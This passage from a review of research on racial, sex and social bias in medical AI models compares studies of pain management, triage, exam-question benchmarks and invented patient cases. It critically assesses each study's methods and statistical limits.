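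Qwen2.5-7B's changes in urgency often favored disadvantaged children. Stating that the family needed an interpreter raised the urgency of 17% of cases and lowered it in 9%, while stating that they spoke English raised it in 5% and lowered it in 14%. Mentioning a low-income neighborhood raised urgency in 9% of cases and lowered it in 3%, while mentioning a high-income one raised it in 2% and lowered it in 14%. Substance use was an exception. Mentioning an active disorder lowered urgency in 20% of cases, compared with 11% when the vignette ruled out any such history.

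Rerun noise can't explain these changes, though sensitivity to any added text could explain many of them.

### Pain

Pain is an obvious place to look for doctors' racial bias in models, but the evidence there is contradictory.

Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI model shows no racial or sex differences in opioid recommendations* reports a test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases. The researchers made 480 versions by giving each case every combination of six races and two sexes, and they found no differences in opioid recommendations by race or sex. Young and Matthews note that the study did not match the random seeds of the answers it compared or measure an instability floor, so the smallest difference it could have detected is unknown.

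In *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, Deb and Rodman (2024) tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro at around the same time and found the opposite. Both models rated Black patients' pain lower than White patients' pain, as human trainees did. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *All Too Human* (2024) reports rates of false beliefs about race of 24% for Gemini Pro, 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 underrated Black patients' pain despite having the lowest rate of false beliefs, so those beliefs can't be the only cause.

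The largest null result comes from Young and Matthews, who tested 24 configurations of 17 models in November 2026. A configuration is one model at one setting, such as with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The models rated pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Most of the evidence comes from 50 cases in Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Each case asks whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be low or high. The researchers compared patients with seven combinations of race and sex against a White male patient.

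Of the 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. The pain ratings are good evidence of equal treatment, because the equivalence test on the Q-Pain cases showed that the true difference was within about a quarter of a point in every comparison. The opioid results are less certain, because the equivalence margin had to be about 16 percentage points to cover every comparison, and a difference that large would matter to patients.

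Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction applied within each configuration, and all six favored Black patients. For example, with reasoning on, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men and women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men. Young and Matthews suggest that feedback training may have caused these differences by making the models extra careful, but they did not test this.

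They also ran the cases with names in place of stated race. The models did not rate pain lower or recommend fewer opioids for Black and Hispanic names, as the researchers had predicted. One model, Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The six cases written for the study used two White men's names, and nearly all of the gap came from one, Greg Baker. The other groups averaged 0.13 points above Greg Baker but only 0.01 above Todd Walsh, so an audit that used only Greg Baker would have reported a bias against White men.

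In a pilot, the models also copied the patient's own pain rating in 61% to 100% of answers when the case included it. A model that copies the rating makes no judgment of its own, so the test finds no bias. Young and Matthews removed the ratings, but if the 40 real cases in the earlier study included any, copying could have hidden a difference there.

Recommendations differed far more between models than between patients given to the same model. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose for the White man in 6% of its answers, while Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%. Gemma 3 12B also recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often when run at higher numerical precision on a commercial server than as a compressed copy on the researchers' computer, though the software and prompt format differed too. A hospital that picks one configuration applies it to everyone, so this variation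 isn't bias. But it could affect a patient's treatment more than any racial difference the study found, and an audit of one configuration can't be relied on for another.

*LLM-Guided Pain Management* tested ten models on 1,000 pain cases, each in 34 versions. Across 3.4 million answers, the models often gave more or stronger opioids to patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. This seems to contradict this null result, but less so for Black patients. The six differences that survived the weaker correction in the November study point the same way, and 1,000 cases can reveal a shift too small to show up in 50. Neither study found the undertreatment of Black patients that is familiar from human care.

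### ChatGPT Health

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice directly to the public. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes its first independent safety test. Physicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers ran each under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance or transport, and whether the case included a remark that could sway the judgment, such as someone playing down the symptoms.

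Only the remark had a significant effect. Half of the 60 cases were borderline, meaning that the physicians accepted either of two neighboring levels of urgency. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) report in the *Peer Review File* for the article that the service's rating shifted in 13.3% of borderline responses with a remark and 3.3% without one. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgent care, so the remarks did more to make the ratings unstable than to lower them. The researchers found no such shift in the clear cases, though one reviewer thought their supplementary results showed an effect on undertriage there too.

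The results for race are too imprecise to be reassuring. The estimated odds of undertriage were 1.96 times as high for Black patients as for White patients, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53. If the service undertriaged 10% of White patients, that estimate would mean it undertriaged 18% of Black patients, with an interval from 5% to 46%. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that the result does not demonstrate equity.

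More responses of the same kind would not have helped much. Only 64 responses concerned clear emergencies, and these covered just two illnesses, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service undertriaged asthma in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetes complication in 5 of 32. One reviewer pointed out that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly affect the output.

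### Why the results conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why their results differ.

| Study | Comparison patient | Runs per prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues (preprint) | No identity | 1 | Large rise in mental health assessments, small changes elsewhere |
| Levartovsky and colleagues | No identity | 1 | More mental health referrals for several groups |
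| Tessler and colleagues | No identity | 10 | Fewer mental health referrals for homeless and Black transgender patients |
| Aljohani and colleagues | No identity | 1, after a stability check | From few changes to very many, depending on the model |
| Young and Matthews | White man | 3 or 5 | No difference by race or sex after correction |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Another race or sex | 1 | No significant difference by race or sex |

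Much of the apparent conflict between studies arises because they tested different attributes. The null results mostly concern race and sex, while the largest effects concern housing, sexual orientation and gender identity. Young and Matthews never described a patient as homeless or transgender. The emergency, gastroenterology and dizziness studies applied all of their descriptors to the same cases, which makes it possible to separate the effect of one attribute from that of another. But the choice of attribute can't explain why homelessness raised mental health referrals in one study and lowered them in another, or why two studies of GPT-4 and Gemini had conflicting results on race.

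Omar and colleagues asked yes/no questions about urgency and mental health in the same cases. The bias scores were at most 2.3% for urgency but as high as 25% for mental health, which is strong evidence that bias depends on the decision. A likely reason is that vital signs and symptoms constrain a judgment of urgency, whereas little in a back pain case bears on mental health, so the model relies on the descriptor.

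All four studies in the table that found sizable effects compared labeled patients with a patient whose identity was not stated, while both studies with null results compared one identity with another. The first design counts the effect of adding any label as bias. That effect accounts for most of the apparent racial effect in Qwen2.5-7B's triage of children. It accounts for only part of the effect of sexual orientation, because results still differed between gay and heterosexual patients. Deb and Rodman are an exception to the pattern, since they compared Black patients directly with White patients and found a difference. The researchers could settle much of this without new experiments by comparing the labeled groups in their existing data with one another.

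Young and Matthews favor the explanation that the studies disagree because they tested different generations of models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed differences by race and gender on the Q-Pain cases, while the models of 2026 showed almost none on the same cases. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test, although the prompts and statistics also changed. But model generation can't explain the disagreement over GPT-4 and Gemini in 2024, and it doesn't fit the dizziness study, which found differences of up to 12 points in 2026. Newer models may no longer show the crudest racial bias in pain cases but still show other biases.

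Random variation between runs could account for many of the one- and two-point gaps in urgency, but not for the large effects on mental health. Random changes would go up about as often as down, and Tessler and colleagues still found a 12-point fall after ten runs per prompt. Noise better explains some of the null results from small studies.

Tessler and colleagues varied how much clinical detail the cases gave, and the differences shrank when the diagnosis was clearer. In the ChatGPT Health test, remarks meant to sway the model shifted its ratings mainly in borderline cases. Aljohani and colleagues repeated their audit on 245 standard teaching cases. GPT-OSS-120B kept its rating after 74% of the added demographic lines, compared with 47% on the real visits, but MedGemma-27B-Text was no steadier on the teaching cases. GPT-OSS-120B may have been steadier because teaching cases tend to be clear-cut,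 or because it had seen similar ones in training.

The clarity of the case probably matters because a descriptor can change a decision only when the case is near the point where the model would switch. Suppose a descriptor multiplies the odds of a treatment by 1.6. If the model would otherwise treat 50% of patients, the rate rises to 62%, but if it would treat 98%, the rate rises only to 98.7%. In the Q-Pain test, 9 of the 17 configurations offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly offer one to any other patient more often.

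The switching point also varies between models. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, gave the ChatGPT Health cases to other models. ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. At their default settings, the other model families caught 94% to 100% and sent 12% to 28%. Nearly all the models could rank the cases by risk very well, so the gap came mostly from how cautious each one was. A case that is borderline for one model may therefore be clear for another, so the same descriptor could change only the first model's decision.

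None of this explains why the mental health effect reversed between the gastroenterology and dizziness studies, which used different complaints and different sets of models. Giving both sets of cases to the same models, with the same referral question, would show whether the complaints or the models caused the reversal.

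## Vignettes that hint at identity or change the wording

Patients rarely tell a chatbot their race, but the model may still have hints of it. The chatbot may have stored the user's name, the user may write in a dialect, and earlier questions in the conversation may suggest the user's background. When a hospital gives a model a patient's notes, those notes also include what previous doctors thought of the patient. A vignette that only states that the patient is "a Black woman" doesn't test how a model responds to these hints or to doctors' opinions.

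### When the label itself changes the answer

If models have learned to be careful when race or gender is stated, tests that state them may make the models look fairer than they are. Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, tested this on 100 everyday moral dilemmas rather than medical cases. Each dilemma offered two options, one better for the person described. One version stated the race and gender of the people involved. Another replaced these labels with a logic puzzle with a single solution, so the model had to work out who was who.

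The researchers compared both versions with one that gave no identity. Hiding the label in a puzzle made models 4.4 percentage points more likely to change their decision against the person, but only 0.9 points more likely to change it in the person's favor. The models in the main analysis solved at least 91% of the hardest puzzles, and the shift remained when the researchers counted only solved puzzles, so confusion doesn't explain it. Three models, including GPT-4o, shifted the other way.

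This is weaker evidence of hidden prejudice than it seems. When the labels were removed, White people lost favor along with every other racial group, and men along with women, so the labels seem to have made the models treat almost anyone who had one more favorably. In a paired medical test, favoring both patients would mostly cancel out, and it would hide a bias only if the label helped some groups more than others. There was some sign of that, since Hispanic people lost the most favor without the label and White and Muslim people lost the least.

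### Four cues for the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of signaling that a user is Black or White, and three of those ways for signaling gender. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking what salary to request, whether an employer was breaking the law, or whether to see a doctor. In the last task, the only medical one, the user describes a symptom, such as two days of unexplained weight loss, and the model answers yes or no. The researchers chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on race or gender.

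They also asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows how often it guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Example | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated race | A stored note that the user is a Black male | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | Tyrone | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
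| Earlier conversation | A question about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The answers depended more on the type of cue than on the group it signaled. In a repeat test, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" to between 72% and 92% of medical questions depending on the cue, while rerunning the same prompts changed that share by only about one percentage point. The gaps between Black and White users were much smaller. For every model and cue, Black users received "yes" answers at 0.98 to 1.08 times the rate for White users.

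These small gaps did not always favor the same group. For each combination of task and model, Tonneau and colleagues checked whether most cues favored one group, favored the other or showed no difference. Individual cues differed from that majority result in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender. In the medical task alone, they differed in about a quarter of comparisons for both race (6 of 24) and gender (5 of 21).

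Tonneau and colleagues say that a test with one cue would get the direction of the difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That is a little too strong, because the count includes cues that showed no difference where most showed one. The majority isn't necessarily right either. Three of the race cues were lists of first names with almost identical effects, so the majority came close to counting the same cue three times. There was hardly a consensus in GPT-5.2's medical answers, where five of the eight race cues disagreed with the supposed majority.

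In the medical task, at least two cues also gave clearly opposite results for race in two of the three models and for gender in all three.

One reason is that each cue changes more than identity. The earlier conversations made prompts four to seven times as long, and dialect changes the grammar of the question. OLMo2 advised seeing a doctor about 8% more often when a question was in dialect than when the same question was in standard English, even though it never guessed that the writer was Black. Testing OLMo2 only with names would have missed this effect, which might have been mistaken for a response to race if dialect had been the only cue tested.

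### Names in triage

Names are the easiest indirect cue to test because a researcher can change one without changing anything else in the chart. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews did not find lower pain ratings or opioid rates for Black and Hispanic names. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) ran a larger test that included triage, and chose their main comparison before collecting data.

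Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether a reversal seen in a study of charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In that study, models favored minority applicants when rating applications one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 12 cases in each field and 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. Each request asked a model to rate a case's priority from 1 to 5, make a yes-or-no decision (in triage, whether to escalate to urgent care) or rank four cases.

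None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the reversal between rating and ranking did not appear. In triage, average ratings for Black and White names differed by 0.003 points on the five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.015 to 0.021. This is good evidence of equal treatment on these cases. The triage rankings were less precise and could easily have missed a shift smaller than about a quarter of a place.

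The order of the list mattered about as much as identity. Across the three fields, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference, though it isn't clear from the data which effect is larger. An audit that always listed the White patient first could report racial bias that was caused by the order.

Vohra and Ravikiran nearly made a similar mistake. In a side test on hiring, their schedule happened to pair Black names with weaker applications, which produced an apparent bias against those names. The bias disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

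They also tested whether models can tell that they are being audited. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked later what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they gave the same answers when the only difference was a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties don't show how the models respond to race. When the applications also differed in quality, the models called it a fairness test only 2% of the time, and they never did when shown only one application. Models therefore probably wouldn't take a name in an ordinary chart as a sign of a test.

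A name may not signal race clearly to a model. Vohra and Ravikiran took their names from a database also used in the triage study by Tonneau and colleagues, and those names led Llama 3.1 8B to guess "Black" only 4.7% of the time and GPT-5.2 only 8.6%. The triage study used different models and didn't measure whether they connected the names with race. Its null result is reassuring about names, which appear in real charts, but a stronger cue might still have an effect. Names also hint at sex and social class, so *EQUITRIAGE* tested name and gender separately.

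### How patients write

The way a patient writes can affect the advice they get, even if it reveals nothing about race. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) made nine kinds of edit, meant to preserve the medical facts, to 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med. The smaller Llama 3 model then read every reply, including its own, and recorded whether the reply advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician or receive some further clinical resource.

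The table shows how much more often the advice changed after each edit than after rerunning the original message, in percentage points. "Less care" means the model newly advised managing at home or stopped advising a visit.

| Edit | Home care: any change | Home care: less care | Visit: any change | Visit: less care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
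| Uncertain wording ("I think", "maybe") | 9.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Colorful wording ("Oh god", "really") | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Extra spaces and line breaks | 6.4 | 3.6 | 0.9 | 4.0 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos. Colorful wording had the largest effect on advice about home care. Advice about further resources usually changed less.

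It's less clear that every edit reduced care overall. If all the columns are shares of the same cases, as the study's definitions suggest, uncertain wording moved home-care advice toward more care more often than toward less. The evidence is stronger for visits. For seven of the nine edits, changes that removed advice to see a clinician increased by more than total changes did, so changes that added it must have become rarer. Gourabathina and colleagues present the results as evidence that the advice is brittle, and don't claim that a particular edit will reliably shift it in one direction.

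The models generally gave women worse advice than men. After most edits, they changed their advice about visits more often for women, and more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit. When the message contained extra spaces, they made about 7% more errors for women than for men. They changed their advice about home care more often for men, but still wrongly advised it more often for women.

However, these gaps compare women and men who had different illnesses and asked different questions, so the women's cases may have been closer to the borderline. Swapping the gender does create paired patients, but the table combines swaps in both directions, so it can't show which gender got less care.

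The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The gaps between patients the model took for women and those it took for men were similar. Something else in the message separated the two groups, which could have been either the complaint or the style.

According to MIT News, the added typos and extra spaces represent patients with limited English or little experience with technology, and the uncertain wording represents patients with health anxiety. The typos imitate limited English poorly because the program inserted or replaced letters at random, producing words like "feWw", whereas someone writing in a second language is more likely to choose an odd word or get the grammar wrong. The typo results are therefore better evidence of how models handle damaged text than of how they treat people with limited English.

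In a further test on 1,333 exam and dermatology cases, seven of the edits each lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 5 to 9 percentage points. The drop was similar whether the text was in capitals or had its gender markers removed, so I suspect the edited versions all share a cause for it. The models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### How doctors write

Doctors' notes contain opinions as well as facts. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether a doctor's unflattering description of a patient changes the care that models recommend. They wrote neutral notes about four patients, one each with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, all conditions that attract stigma. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with stigmatizing ones, seven of each of these kinds:

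- **Doubt.** A patient who "still has 10/10 pain" becomes one who "is insisting" on it.
- **Blame.** A patient who couldn't get to the pharmacy becomes "noncompliant".
- **Maligning.** A patient who typically needs opioids during a pain crisis becomes "narcotic dependent".

Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, chose one of four plans for each patient. The least responsive plan scored 0, the two middle plans scored 50 each, and the most responsive scored 100. For sickle cell pain, the plans ranged from ketorolac, which is not an opioid, to a high dose of hydromorphone, a strong opioid.

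All nine models moved toward less aggressive care, though some hardly changed for certain conditions. A single stigmatizing sentence caused a statistically significant shift, and adding more increased it. Sentences expressing doubt lowered the treatment scores most. Fibromyalgia was affected most, perhaps because no laboratory test confirms it and the model must rely mostly on the patient's account. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted the most and GLM-5 the least.

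Huang and colleagues also ran each note in 128 versions that varied the patient's name, age, gender and race. The sickle cell patient was always Black, so for that note they varied sexual orientation instead of race. These changes had far smaller effects than the wording did, so someone who tested only them would have concluded that the models were close to fair.

However, the results come from only four notes, since the 128 versions share the same underlying text. A higher score also means the patient got more of what they asked for, which isn't always better medicine. For instance, the patient with knee pain may not have needed both an MRI scan and a referral to a surgeon.

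Some of the edits changed the facts too. A patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" became one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early", and a doctor might reasonably prescribe differently after reading that. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which compares models with clinicians on cases altered in gender, style and format, raises the related concern that altered text can hide or play down clinical information. Still, the edits expressing doubt had the largest effect on treatment, and replacing "says" with "claims" leaves most of the facts unchanged, so tone probably accounts for a good part of the shift.

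The researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Having the model reason at length before answering reduced the shift but didn't remove it, and had almost no effect on the cirrhosis case when the note was full of stigmatizing language. Having the model first rewrite the note in neutral terms worked less well. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty identifying the language that influences them. Rewriting may also have worked less well because the researchers told the model to keep every clinically relevant fact, so a changed fact such as frequent overuse could remain in the rewritten note.

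### Why swapping the label misses the wording

In a paired test, both versions of the patient have the same note. If it contains the word "noncompliant", both the Black patient and the White patient are described that way, so the word's effect cancels out. In real notes, clinicians may not use such words equally for both groups. Huang and colleagues cite research on hospital records that found racial bias in how clinicians assess patients' credibility.

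Suppose that Black and White patients are equally ill, but doctors express doubt in 30% of Black patients' notes and 10% of White patients' notes. Suppose also that a model ignores race completely, and that doubt lowers the chance that it recommends strong pain relief from 70% to 50%. Swapping the race on any note changes nothing, so the model passes the paired test. Yet it recommends strong pain relief for 64% of Black patients and 68% of White patients:

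- Black patients: 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%
- White patients: 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%

The four-point gap is the 20-point difference in how often doctors express doubt, multiplied by the 20-point effect of doubt on the model. A label swap measures neither of these. Experiments with altered wording can estimate the effect on the model, but only real notes can show how often each group's records contain such language. Similarly, Tonneau and colleagues point out that the effect of dialect and names on a whole group depends on how many of its members use them. Deleting race from the chart wouldn't close the gap in this example, because the doubt would remain.

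## Exam questions, invented cases and written care plans

A paired vignette can show that a model treats two patients differently, but it often can't show which patient the model treats correctly. Medical exam questions can show this because each has one right answer. If a model answers a question correctly for a White patient and incorrectly for an otherwise identical Black patient, the difference is clearly unjustified.

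Some of the first reports of racial bias in chatbots concerned factual errors. In 2023, Omiye and colleagues tested four commercial models and found that they often repeated debunked claims about racial differences in lung capacity and pain thresholds, according to *Same child, different risk* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Xiao, Huang and colleagues note in *AMQA* (2025) that one of the models, Claude, also used faulty formulas that adjust kidney and lung results for Black patients. The kidney adjustment can make a Black patient's kidneys look healthier than they are and delay treatment.

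### Exam questions with a changed patient

When a model answers the same questions about two patients, the accuracy gap is the share of questions it gets right only for the first patient, minus the share it gets right only for the second. Random changes in its answers mostly cancel out in the subtraction. A drawback of exam questions is that they usually have a clear best answer, while descriptors have the most effect on borderline cases.

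Xiao and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind, now called FairMedQA. They kept 801 of 1,273 US medical licensing exam questions, choosing those in which race, sex and income shouldn't affect the answer. They removed the patient's identity from each question and wrote six new versions, each describing the patient with one trait: Black, White, female, male, low-income or high-income. This produced 4,806 questions, or 2,403 comparisons between two patients. Across twelve models, accuracy was 3 to 19 percentage points higher for the White, male and high-income patients.

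Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers made the versions. They had GPT-4.1 write three sentences of social background for each patient. They gave it the correct answer and instructed it to make that answer more likely in the favorable versions and a wrong answer more likely in the unfavorable ones, if possible by hinting at a wrong diagnosis. GPT-4o mini then answered each question. If the background hadn't changed its answer, GPT-4.1 rewrote the background, up to twice.

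In one example, a man with bladder cancer loses some hearing after chemotherapy, and the question asks how the drug fights the cancer. One version describes a White patient treated at a nationally recognized cancer center, and the other a Black patient who went to a community clinic and whose insurance ruled out some standard treatments. GPT-4o identified the drug as cisplatin in both versions, but for the Black patient it gave the mechanism that damages hearing instead of the one that kills the cancer. That looks more like a misreading of the question than a racial stereotype. Swapping the two backgrounds would show how much race itself contributes, but Xiao and colleagues don't report such a test.

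The results also look as though one version in each pair helped the model and the other misled it. In the benchmark's first release, GPT-4.1 answered correctly for only the White patient in 16.2% of pairs. Its accuracy gap was 14.9 points, so it answered correctly for only the Black patient in about 1.3%. On an earlier benchmark that changed only the label, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o had gaps of 0.5 to 4.2 points by race and sex, compared with 14 to 20 points on this one. Xiao and colleagues take the larger gaps as a sign that their benchmark is better at exposing bias, but they could equally mean that the backgrounds cause most of the errors. The renamed benchmark's data release, *Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark*, still describes the six versions as adversarial.

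Xiao and colleagues ran every model at temperature 0 and did not report how often answers changed when the same question was rerun, but random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain such a lopsided split. FairMedQA measures something useful, since poorer patients' charts often contain distracting social details, but the gap is not the effect of race, sex or income alone.

Noise is a bigger problem in *Beyond Accuracy* by Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026). They gave 150 exam questions to six models, first unchanged and then with each of six openings, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The openings covered both sexes and three racial or ethnic groups. The answer differed from the original in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%.

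The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, at which many would change some answers on a rerun. Purkayastha and colleagues ran each question ten times, enough to estimate how often answers change by chance, but they don't report that rate. They also didn't test an irrelevant opening of the same length, so the effect of simply adding text is unknown too.

Some of the openings also contradicted the question. One introduced a 45-year-old White man before the question described a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma 27B, the most accurate of the six models, changed its answer from a disease of the nerves' insulation to a tumor for four of the six openings. It did so for both White patients and for the Black and Hispanic women, but not for the Black and Hispanic men. Age is a more natural explanation than race, since the nerve disease typically begins in young adults.

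Purkayastha and colleagues count how often an answer changed but not whether it became right or wrong, so their overall rate of 20.3% doesn't show that any group got worse answers. Every model answered the same number of questions, so the rates for individual models should average 20.3%, but the reported rates average 36%.

*Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* (2026) reports stable results for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on questions from the same exam collection. Results varied between groups by less than about 5.7 percentage points, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect. Gaps as large as FairMedQA's highest are therefore unlikely for this model on this test, but the test could have missed a gap of 3 points.

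### Comparing the explanations

A model can give two patients the same answer for different reasons. *MEDEQUALQA* (Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by changing a patient's pronouns to "he", "she" or "they", along with matching words such as "man". The researchers started with 2,000 medical questions and added versions that each left out one important finding, for a total of about 23,000 questions per set of pronouns. GPT-4.1 answered them all and explained its reasoning.

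The researchers scored how similar each pair of explanations was. A separate program turns each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, that roughly represents its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average score was between 0.84 and 0.86 for the three comparisons, and about 5% of pairs scored below roughly 0.73.

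These numbers mean little without a baseline. GPT-4.1 would word its explanation differently if it answered the same question twice, and Ghosh and colleagues don't report how similar those two explanations would be. If their similarity were also 0.85, the pronouns would have had no measurable effect on the average.

Even with a baseline, the score doesn't show whether a difference is trivial or dangerous. Two explanations that discuss the same symptoms in the same terms can score highly but give opposite advice, while a change of style can lower the score without affecting the patient. Purkayastha and colleagues used a similar measure, in which a higher number means the explanations differ more. It was 0.22 for a question where none of the six openings changed the answer, and 0.26 for the double vision case, where four answers changed.

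In three of the four examples that Ghosh and colleagues print, the final answer changes along with the reasoning, although they emphasize that reasoning can shift while the diagnosis stays the same. In one example, about a three-year-old with trouble breathing, GPT-4.1 recommended asthma medicine when the child was a girl and a procedure to remove an inhaled object when the child was called "they".

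The answer may have changed because the girl's version lacked an X-ray finding, rather than because of the pronouns. The second explanation relies on an X-ray showing trapped air in one lung, while the first describes the X-ray as "not shown". Perhaps the girl's version was one of those with a finding deleted. The other two changed answers also cite different findings for each patient. The researchers meant to compare only versions with the same clinical facts, so these pairs need checking before anyone treats them as evidence of gender bias.

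A written explanation is also not a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Comparing explanations is therefore a poor way to measure bias, though it works well for finding cases for a clinician to read.

### Guessing the patient's sex

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* reverses the usual test by asking models to choose the patient's sex. The researchers gave four models 50 cases that did not mention sex and asked them to answer "male" or "female". They then repeated the test with the option to abstain. The table shows the results at a temperature of 0.5.

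| Model | Answered "female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 70% | 100% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 80% |

All four models always called the psychiatry, rheumatology and hematology patients female and the cardiology and urology patients male. But the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case, which each model answered ten times. Repeated answers to one cardiology case can't show whether a model would usually call cardiology patients male.

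The researchers argue that real disease rates can't explain such uniform answers. Depression and anxiety, for example, are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. But if 60% of patients with a disease are women, a model that always answers "female" will be right more often than one that answers "male" 40% of the time. The forced choice shows which sex a model associates with a case, but not how strongly. The high abstention rates suggest that the models often wouldn't have assumed a sex if the prompt had let them avoid it.

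The same researchers then stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. At a temperature of 0.5, the lists for men and women contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases. The average overlap suggests that they typically differed by about one diagnosis out of five. The researchers had ten runs for each patient but did not compare separate sets of runs for the same patient and sex, so it is unclear how much of the difference was noise. Some of it must have been, because raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 for the same patients lowered the overlap for GPT-4o mini from 0.76 to 0.50, on a scale from 0 to 1.

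### Who appears in invented cases

The patients that models invent also show which demographic groups the models associate with a disease. The best-known early example is a 2024 study in which Travis Zack and colleagues had GPT-4 write cases of common diseases. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* reports that, when asked for a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, GPT-4 described a Black patient 97% of the time and a Black woman 81% of the time. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans, but many patients are White.

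In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) at Flinders University in Australia repeated the test with two newer models that reason at length before answering, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. They asked the models to invent US patients, each with one of 18 conditions, including sarcoidosis, lupus, high blood pressure and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. They used ten wordings of the request and ran each 100 times for each condition on each model, which produced 36,000 cases. They subtracted each demographic group's share of real US patients from its share of the invented ones.

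| Group | o3-mini: median difference (range) | DeepSeek-R1: median difference (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 points (−12 to +75) | +31 points (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +1) | −9 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −5 (−37 to 0) | −4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

The largest distortion overstated Black people's share of patients with one condition by 81 percentage points, which means they made up at most 19% of the real patients and at least 81% of the invented ones. o3-mini misstated at least one racial group's share by more than 20 points in 14 of the 18 conditions, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 16. GPT-4 had done so in 12. The models also exaggerated the share of whichever sex was already in the majority.

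Random variation between runs can't explain gaps this large, because each model wrote 1,000 cases per condition. It's less certain that reasoning made the stereotypes worse, because Docking and colleagues compared their results with published figures for GPT-4 instead of rerunning the model. They also read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for 20 cases. The model often chose a group because the disease was "more prevalent in" it, without considering how much more prevalent it was.

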